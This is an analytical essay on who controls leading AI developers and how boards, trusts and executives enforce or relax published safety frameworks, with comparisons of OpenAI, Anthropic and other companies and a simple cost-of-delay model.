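# Board independence and the enforcement of AI safety frameworks in companies without a controlling owner

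## Ownership, control and published safety frameworks

A published safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the protections it must have before it trains or releases such a model, and the people who decide whether those conditions hold. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The developers wrote these documents themselves and can amend them. Following a framework can mean delaying a product that customers are waiting for, so whether a developer follows its own depends largely on who inside the company can overrule the people who would rather release.

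### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders, directors and executives share power in a US company. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter (the company's founding legal document). They cannot ordinarily order the directors to release a product or hold it back. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where the law gives the board of directors authority over the company's affairs. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves budgets and large transactions. Executives do nearly everything else, including preparing most of what the board reads, which matters when the subject is technical.

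Venture capital firms that invest in start-ups usually ask for board seats in return, as *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains. They also take preferred shares with extra rights. Together, the investors often hold most of the votes, so the board that hires and fires the managers answers to them. The paper treats OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as departures from this pattern.

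At the other end are listed companies whose shares are so widely held that no single shareholder has much influence. Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, made these companies famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which examined who could in practice choose the board at the 200 largest non-financial corporations in the United States. In 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth, no owner had a large enough block of shares to do so. Executives picked the candidates and shareholders returned their proxy forms. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership from control. They also had a category for control through a "legal device", such as a special voting share, which lets someone control a company while owning little of it. This category has proved useful for classifying AI developers.

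When a company's shares are widely dispersed, its managers can escape oversight by owners. An investor with 0.01% of the shares bears the whole cost of studying the executives but gets only 0.01% of the benefit, so few investors do it. A founder with 60% of the votes, by contrast, can remove any director who disagrees, which leaves the other shareholders little recourse except to sell their shares or sue.

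Writers on corporate governance mostly treat unchecked managers and controlling owners as threats to shareholders' money. This view doesn't fit safety frameworks well, because a delay for safety costs shareholders money while much of the benefit goes to members of the public who own no shares. The usual remedy for unchecked managers, giving scattered shareholders more power over them, could therefore weaken a framework. A controlling owner whom nobody can dismiss can accept a bad year for the sake of safety, but can also ignore the framework.

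### A threshold and its safeguards

Suppose a developer has a rule for any model that can give a person with an undergraduate degree in biology substantial help in turning a known pathogen into a weapon. The company will not release such a model until filters stop nearly all answers that would provide this help and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are secure against theft by criminal groups. The capability is the threshold, and the filters and the security are the safeguards. Staff run the tests, and the chief executive, perhaps with a committee of directors, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

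Suppose that three weeks before the launch, the testers report that volunteers who used the model did somewhat better than those who did not. It is unclear whether this counts as "substantial" help. An executive who wants to launch can do so without openly breaking the framework. She can read the result as falling below the threshold, accept a filter that stops most answers instead of nearly all, or amend the rule so that it applies only to a stronger model.

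The pressure to find such a way out can be large. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion and its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion. Nearly all of those commitments are for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion is due within twelve months. If the company held back one model, it would still earn income from the models already on sale, but it would also still have to meet these commitments.

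### Three tests of control

The person in control of a company is usually identified by economic stake (the share of the company's value that a holder stands to gain or lose), by votes, or by the power to choose most of the directors. These tests can give different answers. They tend to agree in a company with a single class of shares, each with one vote, because a holder with 30% of the value also has 30% of the votes and strong influence over the board. The leading private AI developers have deliberately separated economic stake, votes and the power to choose directors.

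Amazon and Google are the clearest example of investors without votes. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts their holdings after Anthropic's stock market listing at 14.7% and 13.7% of the capital, all in non-voting shares. Amazon also holds notes, which are loans that can convert into shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%.

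When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the operating company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but the Foundation appoints every director. At Anthropic, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

Delaware has its own legal test, which the state's legislature rewrote in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21. Under section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a person (counted together with affiliates and associates) is now a controlling stockholder in any of these situations:

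- The person owns or controls a majority of the votes in the general election of directors, or of the votes that elect directors who themselves command a majority on the board.
- The person has a right, by contract or otherwise, to bring about the election of nominees of his or her own choosing who make up a majority of the board.
- The person has power equivalent to that of a majority holder, because he or she has at least one-third of those votes and also the power to exercise managerial authority over the business.

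Legislators wrote this definition for conflicts of interest. It helps settle what approvals a deal between a company and a powerful shareholder needs if it is to be safe from challenge in court. The floor of one-third is new. In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery had treated Elon Musk as the controller of Tesla, for the purposes of his pay award, when he held 21.9% of the votes. (The state's supreme court restored the award in December 2025, on the ground that cancelling it was the wrong remedy.)

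The definition does not mention economic stake. As worded, it covers both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust, because each can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic's founders also seem to qualify if they act together through the company that casts their special vote, although the four seats they cannot fill complicate that reading. Stock exchanges use another category, the "controlled company", for a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors, and they exempt such companies from some independence rules. Anthropic claims that status, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes it to the trust's power over the board.

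### How the tests apply to AI developers

The table applies the three tests to eight companies. Anthropic has two rows because its position changed on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading on Nasdaq. The percentages for the other listed companies are rounded, and those for SpaceX date from before its merger with Musk's AI company, xAI. Vanguard is a fund manager that holds shares for millions of savers.

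| Company | Notable economic stakes | Votes | Who can choose most directors | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Vanguard, about 9% | One vote per share; no large block | Shareholders at large | 2025 |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos (founder), about 9% | One vote per share; no majority | Shareholders at large | 2025 |
| Nvidia | Vanguard, about 9%; Jensen Huang (founder), 3–4% | One vote per share; no majority | Shareholders at large | 2025 |
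| OpenAI | Microsoft, about 27%; OpenAI Foundation, 26% plus a warrant; staff and other investors, 47% | No majority through ordinary shares | OpenAI Foundation (all directors) | October 2025 |
| Anthropic before listing | Google, about 14%; Amazon, perhaps mid-to-high teens | The founders' 50.1% share did not yet exist | Long-Term Benefit Trust | June 2026 |
| Anthropic after listing | Amazon, 14.7%; Google, 13.7%; seven founders, about 13% together | Founders' company, 50.1% on general matters; Amazon's and Google's shares do not vote | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven) | November 2026 |
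| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin (founders), about 6% together | Page and Brin, about 52% together | Page and Brin, if they agree | 2025 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg (founder), about 13% | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Zuckerberg | 2025 |
| SpaceX/xAI | Elon Musk (founder), about 42% | Musk, about 79% | Musk | Before the 2026 merger |

OpenAI has sold a lot of stock since October 2025. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports a $122 billion round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and the first $11 billion of another round in November. If the $852 billion includes the new money, and neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought any of the new shares, the March round alone would have cut the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22% and Microsoft's from 27% to about 23%. The Foundation controls the board through special rights,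 so the dilution need not weaken that control.

Fortune (2026) puts Google's stake in Anthropic before the listing at roughly 14%, with a contractual ceiling of 15%. Amazon did not disclose its percentage, so the table uses an estimate that Fortune reports from public filings. The percentages after the listing come from a filing that Anthropic made before it enlarged the offering from 825 million to about 980 million shares. The enlargement would lower them by a fraction of a point. The founders' 13% is calculated from two reported figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder at 3.2% of the Class A shares, which carry ordinary votes, and Infobae's figures put the non-voting class at about 43% of the capital.

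Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia come closest to the dispersed ownership that Berle and Means described, although Bezos and Huang are far from ordinary shareholders. Meta and SpaceX are furthest from it, since each has one shareholder with a majority of the votes. Alphabet is closer to them than to Microsoft, but neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic belong to neither camp, and they are companies "without a controlling owner" only in the economic sense. Each has a body that can choose most of its directors, but the people who run that body do not profit personally from the company. The OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times on a tax filing. Because the foundation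 is a charity, its directors cannot pay themselves the gains. It still has more to give away when the share price rises, which is some reason for caution about how neutral it can be. Anthropic's trust is a purer case of control without a financial stake, because its share carries no economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested".

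Since the listing, Anthropic's founders have also held a 50.1% voting majority on general matters, and they do have a stake. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares and options are worth nearly $20 billion before the cost of exercising the options. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast the 50.1%, and in principle a majority of them decides. They can use it to elect the three directors the trust does not choose and to defeat any general proposal from other shareholders, but not to remove the trust's four directors. Anthropic therefore still has no controlling owner in the full sense of someone with both a stake and the votes to choose most of the board, but it is much closer to having one than it was in October 2026.

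### What enforcement needs

Someone will stop the launch in the biology example only if several conditions all hold. Knowing who controls the company is not enough to tell whether they do.

Enforcing a safety framework starts with a clear rule. A phrase like "substantial help" is easier to dispute shortly before a launch than a test with a pass mark fixed in advance. Some body also needs the authority to refuse a release, because a committee that can only advise leaves the decision with the executive. OpenAI has promised an unusually strong version of this authority. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the company's commitment to Delaware's attorney general that its safety committee can halt a release even where the risk thresholds would allow it.

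The members of that body also have to be independent, but a director can be independent from management, investors or founders without being independent from all three. For example, a director appointed by a venture fund may owe the chief executive nothing and still have a strong reason to dislike a delay that costs the fund money.

Directors' access to information is easier to overlook. The volunteers' results reach them through staff who report to the executives. If those staff summarize the results as "no significant uplift", even a fully independent committee will approve the release unless it can question the testers directly or commission its own tests.

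Directors who block a release also need to know that the people who wanted it cannot quickly replace them. That protection can depend on detailed legal terms. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's nonprofit has the sole right to appoint the operating company's directors but only a non-exclusive right to dismiss them. The safety framework needs equal protection from being rewritten. If executives can raise its biology threshold on their own authority, they can then release the blocked model in full compliance with the framework.

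## Who decides under a published framework

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The directors can intervene, but the published rules rarely require them to act before a launch. On paper, the other large developers give their boards an even smaller role.

### Approval, veto, consultation and briefing

Companies use words like "oversight" for very different powers. The easiest way to tell the powers apart is to ask what happens to a launch if the board does nothing:

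- Under an approval requirement, the launch waits. A board that is busy, divided or short of information holds it up simply by not voting.
- Under a veto, the launch goes ahead. To stop it, a director has to notice a problem, raise it and win a vote.
- Under a right to be consulted, executives have to hear the board out before they decide, but they can then do as they like.
- Under a right to be briefed, executives only have to tell the board, possibly after the launch.

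Directors can dismiss the chief executive, so they have a veto of sorts whatever the framework provides. A framework adds to this when it requires a decision to go to the board, or when it gives a power to another body, such as a committee or a trust.

### Seven frameworks compared

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own thresholds and safeguards, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. When it published the second document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers legal duties, as Anthropic explains on its transparency page.

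The table uses the voluntary document unless it names the other one. OpenAI's may soon change, since the company was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The table describes 2025 versions for the other five companies, which may have reassigned some of these powers since.

| Company and version | Who evaluates and recommends | Who decides on release | Who can overrule | What the board learns, and when | Who approves changes |
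|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Staff test; Safety Advisory Group recommends | Leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) | The board | Its safety committee oversees decisions and can demand reports; no deadline before a launch | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Internal experts assess the risks and draft a report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in one case the board and trust must also approve | The board, under its general legal powers | The risk report, promptly after executives approve it; non-compliance reports every quarter | The board, after consulting the trust |
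| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Staff assess the model and recommend terms for deployment | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | No specific rule | General board oversight; no timetable | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Evaluation team reports any crossed threshold to senior executives | Senior leadership | No specific rule | No specific rule | No approver named |
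| Nvidia, Frontier AI Risk Assessment (2025) | Engineering teams | Depends on risk: a business unit's leader, or an internal committee for the riskiest models | No specific rule | No specific rule | No approver named |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Staff test and prepare a safety case | Internal governance councils | No specific rule | No specific rule | No approver named |
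| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields | A leadership team | No specific rule | No specific rule | No approver named |

Amazon's directors may well ask about new models at every meeting, but no published commitment requires the chief executive to have that discussion with them. If the chief executive skipped it, nobody outside the company could tell.

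Some of the executive arrangements are also less strict than they appear. Microsoft's officers can delegate the decision. At Amazon, reports that a model has crossed a threshold go to the chief security officer, a lawyer, and the senior vice president whose team built the model and presumably wants to release it. Such vagueness is common across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found it unclear who held the final decision or a right of veto.

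### A release at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI had built the model in the biology example. If the help it gave the volunteers is large enough, the model has a "High" capability, and OpenAI's rule is not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. Management has the last word on whether they do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The decision would go through these steps:

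1. Staff test the model and its filters. They write up the results in a capabilities report and a safeguards report, which The Decoder describes as the basis for approval decisions. The board has no part in this.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, judges whether the model has reached "High" and recommends safeguards. It may ask outside experts for an opinion but does not have to. The board has no part in this either.
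3. Leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board may intervene, if it knows that the question has come up.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. It may review what leadership did and ask for more information, and the full board may reverse the decision.
5. If new data come in after the launch, OpenAI can reopen the assessment. The board may act again at this point.

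The board doesn't have to act at any of these steps. OpenAI promised Delaware's attorney general that the committee would have the power to halt releases. That power makes the fourth step a broad veto, but the committee still has to decide to use it.

Much also depends on judgement before the question reaches leadership. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final determination is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how much the testers trust their own methods. In the biology example, the advisory group could reasonably decide either way.

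The process starts much earlier for a "Critical" capability because OpenAI requires safeguards during the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company slowed work on its Astra model for this reason in August 2026.

A second board, the board of a subsidiary called OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees "systemic risk" for the purposes of EU rules. The published text does not expressly give it the right to approve or refuse a launch.

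### The same release at Anthropic

Anthropic organises its process around a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months and which covers all the models it has on the market. A single release doesn't necessarily produce one. Under Anthropic's policy, the biology model would go through the following steps:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The board has no part in this.
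2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board has no part in this unless the exception in the fourth step applies.
3. The two executives promptly send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it. The board is only informed.
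4. If "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This is the one point at which the board must act.
5. The trust may ask for an external review of all or part of the report. The company must consult the board about the choice of reviewers and get the trust's approval for it.

Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. Suppose Anthropic's executives concluded that the biology model was dangerous but that a rival already sold one just as helpful to an attacker. They would need two approvals, whereas they would need none if they concluded that the filters made the model safe enough in its own right.

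This sensibly requires approval where executives are most tempted to excuse a risk, but it also gives them a reason to avoid that kind of argument. A chief executive who admits that the danger is high and points to competitors must go to the board and the trust, but can avoid doing so by taking a more optimistic view of the filters. The scaling officer, whose own decision is at stake, decides how to interpret the policy, including, presumably, what counts as a "major role".

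At least 200 employees receive the full report and could notice if its reasoning had been distorted to avoid a vote. The trust can also bring in reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and the policy gives them 30 days to comment. However, it does not yet require them to finish before the board and trust consider the report, so the model may have been on sale for weeks by the time they object.

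When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than its predecessors, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but its duty to notify the board covers only the periodic report. As the policy is written, directors could learn of the analysis at the same time as the public. The trust is in a somewhat better position because the company must brief it regularly on training, test results and safeguards.

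Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The scaling policy gives this committee no role of its own in a release.

### Why a board may never use its veto

A veto is useful only to directors who have some reason to suspect a problem. In a made-up version of the biology result, nine of thirty volunteers who used the model completed the test task, compared with five of thirty who worked without it. The success rate rose from about 17% to 30%, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. An executive could truthfully tell the board that the testers found "no statistically significant uplift".

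The same numbers are also compatible with a very large effect. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 8 to plus 34 percentage points. A director who saw this interval would probably ask for a bigger trial before the launch, but with only the summary they would have no reason to ask, and the veto would go unused even though nobody had lied.

An approval requirement helps because it puts the matter on the agenda and makes directors put their names to the decision. But directors can approve a two-line summary as easily as they can ignore one, so what they receive matters at least as much as whether they vote. Anthropic's rule is fairly good in this respect because the board and the trust receive the report itself, along with staff criticism of it. OpenAI's committee can demand similar material, but it has to know what to ask for.

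Directors also need the information early. A veto before launch delays the product. After launch, the board would have to withdraw a product that customers have started to build on, and executives could fairly argue that the disruption outweighs a doubtful test result.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Boards in other industries also get information from people other than the chief executive. Banks in particular often use a scheme called the three lines of defence, which Jonas Schuett applied to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023).

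The first line is the researchers and product teams who build the model and deal with its risks day to day. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge those teams. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether everyone else is doing what they are supposed to do and report to the board instead of to the managers they are checking. In the biology example, an auditor could go to the testers, see the nine and the five, and tell the directors that the summary had left out how uncertain the result was.

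The usual objection is that internal auditors are often independent only on the organisation chart. As employees, they have a reason to soften their criticism if an executive influences their pay and promotion, and if they own shares in the company, a delayed launch costs them money. At an AI developer they would also depend heavily on the testers to explain what the tests mean. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three-lines scheme had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge those who brought in business.

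A board can reduce the problem by having one of its own committees hire, pay and dismiss the head of audit. The auditor is still an insider, but insiders can open files and question colleagues in a way that few outsiders can. However, seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. Microsoft, among others, does mention internal audit, as part of its ordinary corporate procedures.

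Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is hard to place in the scheme. The officer oversees the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it, which are second-line duties. But the officer also approves releases with the chief executive, decides what the policy means and proposes changes to it, and so will sometimes be checking their own decisions.

Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, and the policy expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from their task. They would check that the board had received the report on the biology model, but not whether the executives had interpreted the biology results sensibly.

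Anthropic also reviews its own compliance. In 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run certain tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company deserves some credit for publishing these lapses and may well be right that they posed minimal risk, but it made that judgment about its own conduct.

### Reports from staff

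Employees can get information to the board when the official route fails. Anthropic lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a forum for general suggestions and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the scaling policy. In March 2026 it published a revised policy on these reports, which lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach before accusing anyone.

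Under the scaling policy, employees can take complaints to the scaling officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the scaling officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who makes decisions jointly with the officer.

The board receives a quarterly update on all reports of possible non-compliance, including those the company found unsubstantiated, so management can't keep a complaint from the directors by rejecting it. The company must notify the board promptly only if it has both confirmed the breach and found a material safety risk. A complaint made three weeks before a launch might therefore reach the board through the quarterly update about two months after the launch.

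OpenAI's staff can report suspected breaches of the Preparedness Framework under the company's general policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate these reports. The framework includes no promise to pass them on to directors on a fixed schedule.

### Who can change the rules

Anthropic's directors have more formal power over the policy's wording than over most releases. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, which need the board's approval. The board must consult the trust first, but it can approve a change even if the trust objects.

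Anthropic has to publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day it takes effect, but there is no waiting period, so in principle the company could relax a rule and release a model under the new wording on the same day. It has never claimed that its commitments were permanent. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his personal view, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had "always had the ability to revise" the policy, although readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

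OpenAI's directors have less control over the text. Leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework in the same way it decides on releases. For the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department manages the process, and OpenAI presents material changes to the board's safety committee and the Irish directors "for oversight", which is less than approval. The company has 30 days after an update to publish the changes and its reasons, so a looser rule could be in force for most of a month before outsiders learn of it.

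Executives at either company could also leave the biology threshold alone and decide, without asking the directors, that the help was not "substantial".

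## Managerial discretion under commercial pressure

An executive who decides that the biology model's help was not "substantial" may sincerely believe it. But she is deciding three weeks before a launch worth a lot of money, and the test results fit either answer, so her commercial interest can determine her conclusion without her being aware of it.

### How the pressure reaches the decision

The most direct cost of delaying a new model is lost sales. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter. Most customers pay by usage and many have no long-term contract, so they can cut back as soon as a rival offers something better.

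Rivals tend to catch up quickly. According to *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* in Hürriyet Daily News, no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. An eight-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different AI models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers will evidently pay more for a better model, so delaying its release is expensive.

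Computing bills continue while a model's release is delayed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running. That comes to roughly $5.7 billion over eight weeks. A bill that is due either way shouldn't affect the decision to delay, but it can turn a revenue shortfall into a threat to the company's survival. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, so it could get through one delay comfortably. A rule that kept its best model off the market for a year would be much harder to withstand.

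Safeguards use computing power too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

A delay can also alarm investors. In late October 2026 some of them valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The company had disclosed some financial details in between. A fall of that size is much larger than the sales lost in any short delay. Sensible investors wouldn't react so strongly to a model that arrived two months late, but they can't easily tell a careful pause from a model that doesn't work, so an executive who is about to raise money has a reason to avoid a delay they might misread.

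Employees who run the tests face the same pressure because they own shares. If the share price fell 1% below the offer price, each of Anthropic's founders would lose nearly $200 million on paper. A tester would lose less, but the loss may be a larger part of her wealth.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose a delay of *d* weeks costs the company *m* a week and lowers the chance of a disaster by *q*. The company can lose at most *F* in a disaster, and the total harm to everyone is *S*. The delay benefits the company if *qF* is greater than *md*, and society if *qS* is greater than *md*.

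The following figures are invented. The eight-week delay costs $100 million a week, or $800 million in total. The company can lose $1.5 trillion, and the full harm is $50 trillion.

| Fall in the chance of disaster | Expected gain to the company | Expected gain to society | Who gains from an $800 million delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.5 billion | $50 billion | Both |
| 0.01% | $150 million | $5 billion | Society only |
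| 0.001% | $15 million | $500 million | Neither |

The company breaks even when the delay lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.053%, and society breaks even at 0.0016%. If the reduction falls between those two values, a company that cares only about its own money will launch when it ought to wait. The gap exists because shareholders can lose only what they own, so their loss is capped at the company's $1.5 trillion value whether a disaster costs the world $5 trillion or $50 trillion. That value happens to match Anthropic's at its listing, counting staff options, according to tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*.

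The hypothetical cost of delay, $100 million a week, is fairly modest. It equals around 8% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which averaged about $1.3 billion a week. If delay cost $1 billion a week, waiting would have to reduce risk by about 0.53% to be worthwhile.

Nobody can measure these probabilities nearly accurately enough for the calculation. Lowering the estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% reverses the company's decision, and nobody can determine which estimate is right from a trial in which nine volunteers succeed instead of five. An executive who picks the lower number isn't necessarily being dishonest.

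The calculation also counts the company's lost income as society's cost. This overstates the cost if customers buy from someone else and understates it if the model would have sped up medical research. If attackers would mostly switch to another company's equally helpful model, the delay might bring only a tenth of the benefit. Society's expected gain in the second row of the table would then drop from $5 billion to $500 million, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile. This is the credible argument for letting a developer relax its safeguards when competitors have none.

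Managers may not share the costs and losses in the same proportion as shareholders. Suppose an executive owns 1% of the company (the figures are again invented). A delay would cost her $8 million, and a disaster would cost her $15 billion. If the delay lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it saves her an expected $15 million, so she has the same reason to wait as any other shareholder. But if she also gets a $20 million bonus for launching this quarter, the delay costs her $28 million. She launches, although shareholders and the public would be better off if she waited.

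A little concern for other people can be enough to make her wait, because the harm to the public is so large. Without the bonus, and with a fall in risk of 0.01%, waiting saves her $1.5 million and costs her $8 million. If she counts each dollar of harm to the public as a fifth of a cent of harm to herself, the benefit of waiting rises by $10 million, and she waits.

Diversified shareholders also have more to lose than the calculation implies, because a $50 trillion disaster would damage the rest of their portfolios too. An index fund should therefore want more caution than a founder whose whole fortune is in one company, but it isn't clear how the fund could influence managers three weeks before a launch.

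### Amoral drift

Companies might not care about strangers even if most people do, at least slightly. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained why in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They started from the familiar view that a company should make as much money as it can and leave its owners to do good with the proceeds. This works only if the owners can undo the harm at least as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. It fails for a released pathogen, because donations can't undo the release.

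Shareholders who care about such harm may therefore want the company to earn less. But a takeover can defeat them through what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift. Suppose a company's shares are worth $80 if it is careful and $100 if it is reckless, and a bidder who intends to be reckless offers $90. A holder of 0.01% knows that her decision will almost certainly not determine whether the bid succeeds. If she refuses, the harm happens anyway and she is $10 a share poorer. So she sells, as does everyone else, and the company becomes reckless even if most of its shareholders would have voted against the change.

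Whether a company drifts depends on how its shareholders think about responsibility. In ProMarket's account of Hart and Zingales's paper, shareholders who judge an action only by its consequences will let the company drift unless something prevents hostile takeovers, while those who follow Kant and ask what would happen if everyone acted as they did need not let it drift. Hart and Zingales favour letting shareholders vote on company policy, where each has to consider the result for everyone. They developed this remedy further in *The New Corporate Governance*, which proposes that companies should maximise shareholders' welfare rather than market value.

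After OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies, arguing that a company can't fully insulate itself from the profit motive by adopting a structure that puts a social purpose first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the same concept to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the chapter, Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and the staff OpenAI could not replace together got the chief executive reinstated after the nonprofit's board dismissed him.

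This stretches the original theory considerably. No one can mount an ordinary hostile bid for OpenAI or Anthropic, because a foundation chooses most of OpenAI's directors and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's. If these companies drift, it has to be because they need investors, computing suppliers, customers and staff who could go elsewhere. Amazon has no vote at Anthropic but hardly needs one to influence the company. Grandhi describes it as a shareholder, lender, cloud provider, reseller, customer and competitor. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

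One reply is that a reputation for safety is worth money. More than half of the Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, and such firms don't want a supplier constantly in the news for breaches. This probably restrains developers, but mainly from frequent and visible failures. Corporate buyers worry about leaked data and sabotaged code because they would suffer from them. They have much less reason to pay extra for a small reduction in the chance that a stranger makes a pathogen. They also can't see when a company has prudently held back a launch.

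Developers sometimes turn business away. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its policies provided 5–7% of its revenue between January and September 2026, according to Grandhi. That is about $1.7–2.3 billion. Anthropic cut these customers off in August, so it was willing to give up significant income, although it had been collecting money from them for months.

Executives may find it hard to ignore staff who care about the mission and are hard to replace, but staff can use that power against the board as well as for it, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. Those who object most may also leave. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head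 of alignment science agreed with him the next day. A public resignation embarrasses a company before a share sale, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next launch.

I think these replies rule out the strongest version of amoral drift, in which no company can keep to a purpose that costs money.

They don't rule out a weaker version, in which pressure makes each decision slightly more favourable to the launch.

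### Reading a threshold narrowly

The simplest way for managers to use their discretion is to decide that a model has not reached the threshold. Outsiders can rarely check such a decision, but the public record is unusually full for one Anthropic threshold, which covers AI that speeds up AI research.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold in its older policy. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold, which was a reasonable way to avoid relying entirely on one doubtful judgement.

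The policy that replaced it that month has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The company said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. But it matters to anyone who had thought the threshold referred to productivity, because researchers could work twice as fast without progress doubling, for instance if they were short of computing power.

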